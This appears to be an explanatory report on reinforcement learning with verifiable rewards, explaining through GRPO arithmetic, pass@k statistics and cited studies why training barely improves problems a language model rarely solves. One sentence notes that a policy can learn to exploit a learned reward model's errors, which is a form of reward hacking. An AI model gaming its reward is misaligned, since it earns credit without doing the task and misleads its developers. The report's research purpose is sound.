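# Why reinforcement learning stalls on problems a language model rarely solves

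## How reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models. The method became famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of a model that acquired much of its reasoning ability this way. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the checking programs' mistakes.

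Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks greatly raises a model's success rate on problems it already solves some of the time, but barely raises it on problems it almost never solves. The usual explanation is that a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Understanding this explanation, and where it might be wrong, requires knowing how a model produces an answer and how training uses that answer.

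### Tokens, policies and rollouts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in the problem and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. (A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1, which DeepSeek used to train its first reasoning model, they stay as the model computed them.)

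A language model gives each possible next token a probability based on the problem and the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any problem, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over every response it could write. Reinforcement learning researchers generally call this distribution the policy, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In this report, the policy is the model being trained, and the base model is that model just before reinforcement learning began, including any earlier training. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy.

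Any particular rollout is very unlikely. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 99%, it will produce that exact solution about once in 23,000 attempts. But a problem usually has many acceptable solutions, which differ in phrasing, notation or method, and the model's chance of solving the problem is their combined probability. Training can raise that total without making the model reproduce any one of them word for word.

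### The reward

A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check gives to a rollout, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the model must put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. In competitive programming, the check compiles the model's program and runs it on test cases. DeepSeek used both kinds of check. The exact reward values matter little. *Tulu 3*, for example, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1.

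Mathematics and code suit the method because checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, and because a check can accept solutions that nobody anticipated. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains that comparing a program's text with a reference solution fails because many different programs do the same job, whereas tests check only what the program does. Essays can't be tested this way, so developers usually train a separate reward model to predict human preferences for qualities like helpfulness or tone. The policy can learn to exploit that model's errors. DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training for this reason, and also because retraining them takes a lot of computation.

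Automatic checks also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognized only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. For example, a checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Code tests tend instead to accept wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests of one popular benchmark 80-fold, measured success fell by as much as 29%. Both kinds of error matter most for problems that a model rarely solves, because one misjudged answer in a hundred attempts can make a problem the model has solved look unsolved, or the reverse.

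The reward also depends only on the outcome, so a rollout that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns 1, while one that reasons correctly for forty lines and then makes a mistake in the last step earns 0.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the research on this subject uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The *Tulu 3* team used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response will score. PPO then judges each response against the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same problem, so that the policy's own average serves as the yardstick. (The original version scored rollouts with a learned reward model. In RLVR the automatic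 check takes its place.)

A GRPO step begins by sampling a group of G rollouts from the current policy for each problem in a batch. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per problem in *DeepSeekMath*. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, it used 16 rollouts per problem and 32 problems per step. The check then assigns each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G.

Next the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

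A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage A_i measures how much better or worse rollout i did than its group. Its sign sets the direction of the update, and its magnitude sets the strength. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward, so under GRPO a correct answer worth 10 would have the same effect as one worth 1.

Then comes the update itself. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, give the core of it in one line: the algorithm changes the model's parameters so as to increase the average, over the group, of

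A_i × log π(y_i | q)

where π(y_i | q) is the probability that the policy assigns to rollout y_i given the problem q. Where A_i is positive, increasing this quantity means making the rollout more probable, and where A_i is negative it means making the rollout less probable. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the update pushes the forty sound lines down together with the slip that followed them. Over many rollouts such accidents should partly cancel, because sound lines also turn up in solutions that succeed.

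The standard version also includes two safeguards. Clipping removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio of its value at sampling time, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty lowers the training objective as the policy drifts away from a reference model, typically an earlier version of itself.

Suppose G = 8 and one rollout succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, which is about +2.65. Each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. One strong push upward balances seven weak pushes downward. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

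| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, so every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however much computation the rollouts used. A group in which every rollout fails is called a zero-success group.

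A group with no successful rollouts gives the update no direction. The model's chance of solving that problem can still rise or fall, because updates from the rest of the batch change the same parameters. GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that the policy learns from rollouts it produced itself, without being shown worked solutions, so a correct approach that never appears in those rollouts gets no reinforcement.

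### Pass rate, pass@k and coverage

The pass rate of a problem, written p, is the probability that one rollout solves it. It depends on the model, the sampling settings and the token limit, since a rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer fails. Chen and colleagues presented three programming problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for Codex, OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter code model. Codex has a 0.5% chance of solving the third problem in one try and about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries.

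That second figure is a pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of solving a problem in one rollout, a GRPO group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of containing at least one success. The chance of at least one success rises to about 47% with 64 rollouts (pass@64) and 92% with 256. The same model can therefore look nearly incapable or nearly reliable on the same problem, depending on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

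Nobody observes p directly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number of samples n, count the c that pass, and compute what share of all possible selections of k samples contains at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 200 samples, the naive calculation gives a pass@64 of 47% and the corrected one gives 54%. A gap that large can easily matter when testing whether training changed a model's success rate on a problem it rarely solves.

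Coverage is the share of problems in a set that a model solves at least once in a stated number of rollouts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that Google's small Gemma-2B model had a coverage of 0.02% on a set of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem, and 7.1% with 10,000. The number of rollouts must be stated because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, would eventually solve everything if it could sample forever. Expected coverage is the average of pass@k over the set. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) argues for describing it as an average success rate, since "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not within reach. Below, a "hard problem" is one whose pass rate is near zero for a named model, number of rollouts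 and token limit.

Average accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, so its average accuracy on a single attempt is 26%. Training raises its success rate on A to 95% but lowers it on B to 0.01%, which brings average accuracy to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both (its pass@256 on B is over 99%), while the trained model would solve A but have only about a 2.5% chance of solving B. Expected coverage therefore falls from nearly 100% to about 51%.

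Real models show the same pattern, though less clearly. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR. The trained model ProRL beats its base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model solves more of the problems at least once when both get many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported a milder version. Reinforcement learning improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy when it answered by majority vote over several rollouts, but barely changed its pass@k. The DeepSeek researchers concluded that the training had probably made correct answers easier to get from the model without changing its underlying abilities much.

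Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a model's average score substantially, but most problems that the model could not solve beforehand stay unsolved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, with no worked solutions to imitate during its reinforcement learning. Yet *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports negligible improvement on problems where the base model's success rate was at or near zero. There are some exceptions. In experiments in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although they lost the ability to solve some of these with further training.

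## Which problems improve in training, and how difficulty is measured

A model's average score doesn't show which problems it got better at. To find out, researchers sample many rollouts per problem from the base model, sort the problems by how often it succeeded, train the model, and then sample again. Several groups have done this, mostly with small open models and competition mathematics, and got similar results: the largest gains were on problems with intermediate pass rates, and there was almost no gain on those with the lowest. The sorting is the weakest part of this method because pass rates near zero are hard to estimate. If the model never solves a problem in the sample, the true pass rate may still be slightly above zero, the token limit may be too low, or the answer key may be wrong.

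### Gains by starting pass rate

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* gives a detailed breakdown. Its researchers trained two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of high school competition problems. Before training, they sampled 256 rollouts per problem and sorted the problems into six bins by number of successes. On the training problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained this much in four of the bins:

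| Successes in 256 rollouts before training | Starting pass rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (measured) | +0.5 points |
| 1–4 | 0.4–1.6% | +0.6 points |
| 17–64 | 7–25% | +24.7 points |
| 65–128 | 25–50% | +36.6 points |

The pattern also held for the larger model and for 500 test problems outside the training set. Of the 78 test problems that the smaller base model had solved 65 to 128 times, 83.3% moved into the top bin after training and only one fell to a lower bin. Of the test problems it had solved one to four times, 61.1% stayed in the same bin and 16.7% dropped to zero successes.

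The gains in the two bins are far apart in percentage points but fairly close in proportional terms. A problem at the midpoint of the 1–4 bin has a pass rate of about 1%, so a gain of 0.6 points multiplies it by about 1.6. At the midpoint of the 65–128 bin, a gain of 36.6 points raises the pass rate from about 38% to 74%, which multiplies it by about 2. The difference is still large for anyone using the model, since a model that used to fail 99 times in 100 and now fails 98 times is hardly more useful on that problem.

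Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found the same hump on a finer scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, using GRPO, and compared each problem's success rate before and after. In their main results, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training problems that started at about 40% gained the most, about 45 points. On test problems, those that started at about 60% gained the most, about 35 points.

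That shift matters because a model that is right 60% of the time can already get the answer by majority vote over several rollouts. So on unfamiliar problems, training mainly made the model reliable where it was already right more often than wrong. Some of the larger gain on training problems must be specific to those problems.

To see what had improved, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, check whether each rollout contained all the essential steps of a reference solution and, if so, whether it carried them out without errors. Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan for these problems, and training improved execution more than planning at all three sizes. This fits the hump well, because making fewer errors helps a lot when a model finds the right approach but makes mistakes half the time, and doesn't help much when it never finds the approach. The researchers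 suspect that planning is a bigger obstacle in advanced competition problems, which they did not grade this way.

The same shape appears between training steps. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tracks how much a problem's success rate changes by the next time training returns to it. Problems that the model had solved in one to six of eight rollouts gained 16 to 18 points, compared with 5 and 2 points at the two ends of the scale. The paper describes this as a p(1 − p) shape, where p is the pass rate; p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half and is zero when p is 0 or 1. The measured gains are flatter than this curve. At a pass rate of one in eight, p(1 − p) is less than half its peak value, yet the gain was close to the maximum. One likely reason is that a count out of eight is a very rough estimate of the true pass rate.

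A larger model gave a similar result on harder problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 throughout the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero mathematics training. Noukhovitch labelled a problem "hard" if the model failed it in all 32 rollouts before training, and divided the rest evenly into "medium" and "easy". Average pass rates started at 0% for hard problems, 3.8% for medium and 22.7% for easy. The average over all 30 problems rose steadily during training, mostly because of gains on the easy problems. At the end, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 rollouts.

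Noukhovitch calls this the "Matthew Effect", an old name for the rich getting richer. The post also evaluates models on code and on agentic tasks, which take many steps to complete, whereas *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* and Qin and colleagues tested language models only on mathematics. With only thirty problems, a handful could change a group's average. But the result agrees with the larger samples from MATH, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports improvement on easy subsets and minimal gains on harder ones.

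### Differences among rarely solved problems

An average over a bin can hide large differences among its problems. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) took problems on which a base model's measured pass rate was above zero but below 10% and asked whether anything known before training predicts which of them will improve.

Duan compared 18 models trained from two base models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Different research groups produced most of the 18, using different data and algorithms. Two of them learned from another trained model's predictions rather than from a verifiable reward. The comparison used the same competition problems for every model, with 64 rollouts per problem from each trained model and, for most problems, 256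 from each base model. Duan removed problems whose text matched entries in several of the public training sets.

A problem's starting pass rate only weakly predicted its average gain in training. The rank correlation between the two was 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

The correlation could be weak because the gains are random, with each training run improving a different set of problems that nothing measured beforehand could predict. To test this, Duan split the runs for each base model into halves, averaged each problem's gain within each half, and checked how well the averages agreed. A standard formula converts that agreement into a "noise ceiling", the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so the average gains were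 highly predictable in principle, but pass rate predicted them poorly. Squaring each correlation and dividing by the square of the ceiling suggests that pass rate accounted for about 4% of the predictable variation in one model and 10% in the other.

The high ceiling applies to averages over several runs. In a single run, the component shared by all runs accounted for 28% of the variation in gains for the DeepSeek model and 36% for Qwen2.5-Math. Sampling noise accounted for only 5 to 7%, and the rest, more than half for both models, was specific to that run. A model's gain on one hard problem in a single run therefore still depends a good deal on luck.

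The pattern of gains that runs share seems to depend on the base model rather than on the problems. On 152 problems that both base models could solve at least occasionally but no more than half the time, the gains of one model correlated with those of the other at only 0.25. Labels for topic, number of steps, amount of calculation or need for a key insight explained about 2% of the predictable variation. The pass rate of a related 7-billion-parameter model predicted gains much better than the base model's own pass rate, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. The best predictor of a single new run was another group's trained version of the same base model, but that doesn't help much with a model that nobody has trained yet.

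Two differences probably explain most of the apparent conflict between Duan's results and the table from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, where gains rise from under 1 point in the 1–4 bin to almost 25 in the 17–64 bin. First, the table covers problems the model trained on, while Duan's problems were new to the models. Second, the average gain per run was only 1.5 to 7.6 points on the narrower set that Duan analysed for Qwen2.5-Math. Duan also left out problems with no successes, so the study provides no evidence about the table's bottom row. Pass rate still separates hopeless, middling and nearly mastered problems, but it is a poor way to choose which problems to keep among those a model solves between 1 and 25 times in 256.

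### What a measured zero means

If a model fails a problem in all of its rollouts, the estimated pass rate is zero, but the true one may not be. Setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the highest pass rate that those failures leave open at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 256 rollouts, as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* notes, the bound is about 1.2%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of rollouts. The bound is much looser for the smaller samples that researchers often use to label problems:

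| Rollouts, all failures | Highest pass rate left open | Chance that a problem with a 1% pass rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 72% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 8% |

The model failed all 32 rollouts on each of Noukhovitch's hard problems, but its true pass rate on some of them could still be more than twice the medium group's average of 3.8%. A problem with a true pass rate of 3.8% would have about a 29% chance of landing in the hard group because the model failed all 32 rollouts. The true pass rates of the hard and medium groups therefore overlap, probably by a lot.

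Even a 1.2% pass rate can matter in training. If training visits a problem 20 times with 16 rollouts each, a policy with that pass rate will solve it about four times. Zero successes in 256 attempts therefore shows that successes will be scarce, but training may still produce some for the algorithm to learn from.

The same arithmetic affects claims about problems that drop to zero. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* reports that 16.7% of the test problems in the 1–4 bin had no successes after training, and takes this as evidence that training can make rarely solved problems even less likely to be solved. But even if training had changed nothing, a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 256 would have a 37% chance of scoring zero in a fresh set of 256 rollouts. The chance would be 13% at 2 in 256 and 2% at 4 in 256. If pass rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 256 were equally common, about 14%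 of the problems would drop to zero through resampling alone. The bin also seems to have been small, since the published percentages would fit 3 problems out of 18. These figures are therefore weak evidence that training makes rare successes rarer, though it may well do so.

Crossings in the opposite direction need the same caution. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the problems that the model learned to solve and then lost had no successes in 256 rollouts from the base model, at least one after 2 passes through the training data, and none after 20. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.5% would have no successes in one such test and at least one in the next about 20% of the time. Some of the crossings could be real, and some are surely problems with pass rates too low for the test to detect reliably. A researcher can estimate how many crossings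 are due to chance by sampling the base model a second time and counting the problems that cross without training.

### Regression to the mean

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *MagicBeanStalk*. They collected about 1,250 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight rollouts. They then trained the model on new problems derived from these and tested it on the originals. The trained model solved 25.0% of the originals at least once in eight tries, but the untrained model solved 9.5% when the researchers sampled it again. Training therefore accounts for only the difference, about 15 percentage points.

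Problems selected because the model failed them tend to look easier on a second test even if the model has not changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Some of the failures were just bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time will usually show no successes in eight rollouts, get the label "hard", and then appear to improve if one of the next eight succeeds. The bias is reversed for problems the model solved every time, which tend to look slightly worse when retested.

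This makes the central finding more secure for problems at the bottom of the scale. A problem with a measured pass rate of zero can't score any lower on the second test, so noise can only add to its apparent gain. The 0.5-point gain that *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* reports in its zero bin therefore probably overstates the effect of training, as does the small rise that *What Outcome RL Buys* reports at the bottom of its scale. Noukhovitch's hard group barely improved, even though some of its problems probably started with pass rates of several percent.

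Noise can also create patterns in comparisons between runs. Every gain in Duan's main analysis subtracts the same estimate of the base model's pass rate. If that estimate is too low for some problem, all the runs will seem to improve on it, and the shared error will look like agreement between them. Duan therefore repeated the analysis with separate sets of base-model rollouts for each side of the comparison. The noise ceilings fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math, so the agreement between runs was mostly real. The general remedy is to sort problems with one set of rollouts and measure their starting pass rates with another, which requires only extra computation.

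### How many rollouts a label needs

Noise does more damage in research that depends on knowing which individual problems are hard. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) identified a set of MATH problems on which the model occasionally produced correct rollouts but barely improved, and called them unlearnable. To check how stable that set was, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times with GRPO on 1,023 MATH problems, changing only the random seed. They used the first paper's threshold for difficulty, a pass rate of 10% or less.

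The problems labeled "unlearnable" did improve in training, but slowly. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps (95% interval 0.026 to 0.059), compared with 0.112 for a group of learnable problems and 0.380 for easy ones.

The membership of the set was much less certain. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 problems that fell below the threshold in 128 rollouts. Their original rule for combining the five training runs dropped any problem that earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74. Dropping only the problems that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. Using a single run left between 145 and 150, so the size of the set hardly depended on which run was used, but changing the rule for combining runs tripled it. Of the 218 problems that the original rule dropped, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 rollouts.

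If a problem must look hard in every run, each additional run removes more borderline cases instead of averaging out the noise, until only problems with a pass rate of practically zero remain. The rule about earning no reward then removes those too, so with enough runs the set would end up empty.

To see how much of the instability came from sampling, Chakma and colleagues evaluated one unchanged model twice, with 32 rollouts per problem each time. They measured agreement as the number of problems classed as hard in both evaluations, divided by the number classed as hard in at least one. Agreement was 0.80 between these two evaluations and 0.75 between models from different training runs. About four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs would therefore have occurred even if the training had been identical.

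Agreement of this kind can be calculated in advance. Let q be the probability that a problem with pass rate p gets the label "hard" in N rollouts. Two independent evaluations both call it hard with probability q², and at least one does with probability 2q − q². Summing each quantity over all the problems and dividing gives the expected agreement:

agreement = Σ q² / Σ (2q − q²)

With eight rollouts and a 10% threshold, a problem counts as hard only if every rollout fails, because one success gives a pass rate of 12.5%. The probability of all eight failing, q, is 0.92 for a problem with a 1% pass rate and 0.43 for one with a 10% pass rate. A set of only 1% problems would have an expected agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.27 for a set of only 10% problems. Agreement therefore depends on how many problems lie close to the threshold.

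For the model and problems that Chakma and colleagues studied, the calculation gives an agreement of 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16, which are typical group sizes in GRPO. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, with a projected 242 for 0.90 and 2,111 for 0.95. The researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data, and both measurements were slightly high but within the predicted ranges. These numbers won't apply to other models or problem collections, since a collection with few borderline problems needs far fewer rollouts.

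It is better to pool a fixed number of rollouts into one estimate of a problem's difficulty than to split them into blocks. When Chakma and colleagues used 128 rollouts for a single estimate, agreement between two evaluations was 0.88. When they split them into four blocks of 32 and required a problem to look hard in every block, agreement fell to 0.79.

Bad difficulty labels don't necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues also trained models with two versions of the difficulty rule, one of which discarded more than five times as much of the usable training signal as the other. The results on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Unstable labels do more harm to explanations of why particular problems resist training, because those explanations depend on identifying the right problems.

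### Token limits and answer keys

More rollouts reduce random error, but they can't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time. The most important example is a tight token limit, because a rollout cut off before the answer scores zero.

Lu and colleagues measured how the token limit affects difficulty by testing gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems, excluding those that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, solved every time. The model failed 33.1% of the problems in all eight rollouts with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but only 10.6% with a limit of 64,000. The model and problems were the same, so about two thirds of the problems it never solved at the shorter limit were hard because of that limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* reports a similar effect. Its base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems at least once in 64 rollouts, and 44% when the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens.

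A token limit can also distort the measurement of what training achieved. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, whether a rollout finished explained 48% of the differences in reward between rollouts for the same problem early in training, and 21% later. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to finish within the limit. Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b under a 16,000-token limit on existing problems of suitable difficulty, and its average over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.3% to 67.1% at that limit. With a 32,000-token limit, the trained model scored 72.0%, lower than the 75.9% it scored before training. At least for this training set, much of the improvement seems to have come from fitting solutions within the limit.

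Duan encountered a related problem with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which often fails to end with a final answer in the required box. Reinforcement learning fixes this quickly, which looks like progress on hard problems. Duan therefore restricted the main analysis to the 249 of the model's 395 rarely solved problems for which at most a quarter of the base model's rollouts lacked a final answer.

Token limits don't always matter this much. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the share of rollouts cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two tests at the same limit. That model writes short solutions to MATH problems, so the same can't be assumed for a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens or a model with messier output. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers could not extract an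 answer from 79% of the rollouts under their limit, and they refused to count the result as evidence.

A problem's difficulty label also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues found that switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b, with the limit fixed at 32,000 tokens, moved 32.3% of problems between the categories of never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Difficulty labels published for one model may therefore mislead researchers using another, even if the labels are based on many rollouts.

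A problem with a wrong answer key will usually look impossible, because the checker marks every correct solution as a failure. A stronger model or a higher token limit does not fix this. Lu and colleagues generated mathematics problems with their own method and asked three leading models to check 150 of them. All three models rejected the supplied answer for 8% of the problems, and at least two confirmed it for 80%. These models can also be wrong, especially on difficult problems, and machine-written problems may have more wrong keys than competition problems do.

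Problems with wrong answer keys can make up a large part of the hardest group even if they are rare in the whole pool, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. In a pool of about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b failed 6.3% in all eight rollouts with a 32,000-token limit. If 2% of the pool had wrong keys and the model never produced the answers in those keys, those problems would make up nearly a third of the group. Training would improve the model's score on them only if it learned to give the wrong answers.

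Lucky guesses can make a problem look solvable when the model has no valid solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and many other competition answers are small integers, so the model may still guess the right number once in a few hundred attempts. When a problem has one success in 256 attempts, someone has to read that rollout to find out whether correct reasoning produced the answer.

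## Why rare success produces little learning

The usual explanation for the stall on hard problems has four steps:

1. A problem's own rollouts can move the policy toward a solution only if at least one of them succeeds.
2. When the pass rate p is low, most groups contain no success.
3. The few groups that do contain a success give a small and noisy push.
4. Nothing else in training raises p.

Most of this argument concerns one problem at a time, so we can test that part with simple arithmetic and a very small mathematical model. Only the claim that nothing else raises p depends on the other problems in the batch, because their updates change the same parameters.

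### Learning from a group of failures

Under GRPO, every rollout in a group with no successes gets an advantage of zero, so the reward-driven part of the update needs at least one success. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue that no refinement of the algorithm removes this need, and that training of this kind makes no progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for training with a KL penalty. If the pass rate is exactly zero, every response earns the same reward, so changing the starting policy would only add to the penalty, and that policy is already the best one for the problem.

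Other algorithms can learn something from a group of failures. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's mean reward with an estimate that never reaches zero, (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes in n rollouts. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so each failure, with a reward of 0, gets a negative advantage. But this teaches the model little about which response is right, because the update moves probability from those eight responses to everything else the model might write, and on a hard problem nearly all of that is wrong too.

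*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets a more useful signal from groups of rollouts with no successes by showing the correct solution to a copy of the model and training the policy to match the copy's predictions. The solution adds information that the rollouts don't contain, so the policy can learn without a successful rollout.

### How often a whole group fails

As in the formula for pass@k, the chance that all G rollouts fail is (1 − p)^G:

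| Pass rate p | Chance of a zero-success group, G = 8 | Chance of a zero-success group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the first success takes about 1,000 rollouts on average, whether they are split into about 125 groups of eight or about 16 groups of 64. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that a larger group is more likely to include a success but does not make successes less rare. A training run that includes the problem 20 times, with 16 rollouts each time, has only a 27% chance of producing a success.

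Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and several groups have measured how many of these problems give no signal. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 rollouts for each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 25.8%.

Other counts also include groups in which every rollout succeeds, since those have zero advantages too. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 51.3% of groups of eight were all failures or all successes when they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used published pass rates for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight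 and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal.

It is harder to show that zero-success groups hold a model back. Zhang, Han and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that relative test scores tended to be lower when the share of zero-success problems was higher (a correlation of −0.86). But a weaker model has more problems on which every attempt fails, so the correlation would appear even if zero-success groups did no harm.

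### A weak push even with unlimited rollouts

The stall has two separate causes, which explanations often merge. The first is finite sampling, which leaves most groups without a success. The table points to this cause, which enough rollouts would remove. The second is that the average update toward a solution is small when p is low, and it would stay small even if every group had infinitely many rollouts.

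The smallest model that shows this has a policy with only two possible outcomes, correct and wrong. A single adjustable number z, called a logit, sets the pass rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, p is 50%, and when z is −4.6, p is about 1%. Training changes z, and p follows. The derivation takes three steps:

- The slope of p with respect to z is dp/dz = p(1 − p).
- Plain policy gradient, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, climbs the expected reward. Here the expected reward is p itself, so z moves at the rate dz/dt = p(1 − p).
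- Multiplying the two gives the speed at which the pass rate improves: dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]².

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because low p slows learning in two ways. Successes are rare, so z rises slowly, and a given increase in z barely changes p. For example, adding 0.7 to z doubles the odds of success, which raises a pass rate of 30% to 46% but raises 0.1% only to 0.2%.

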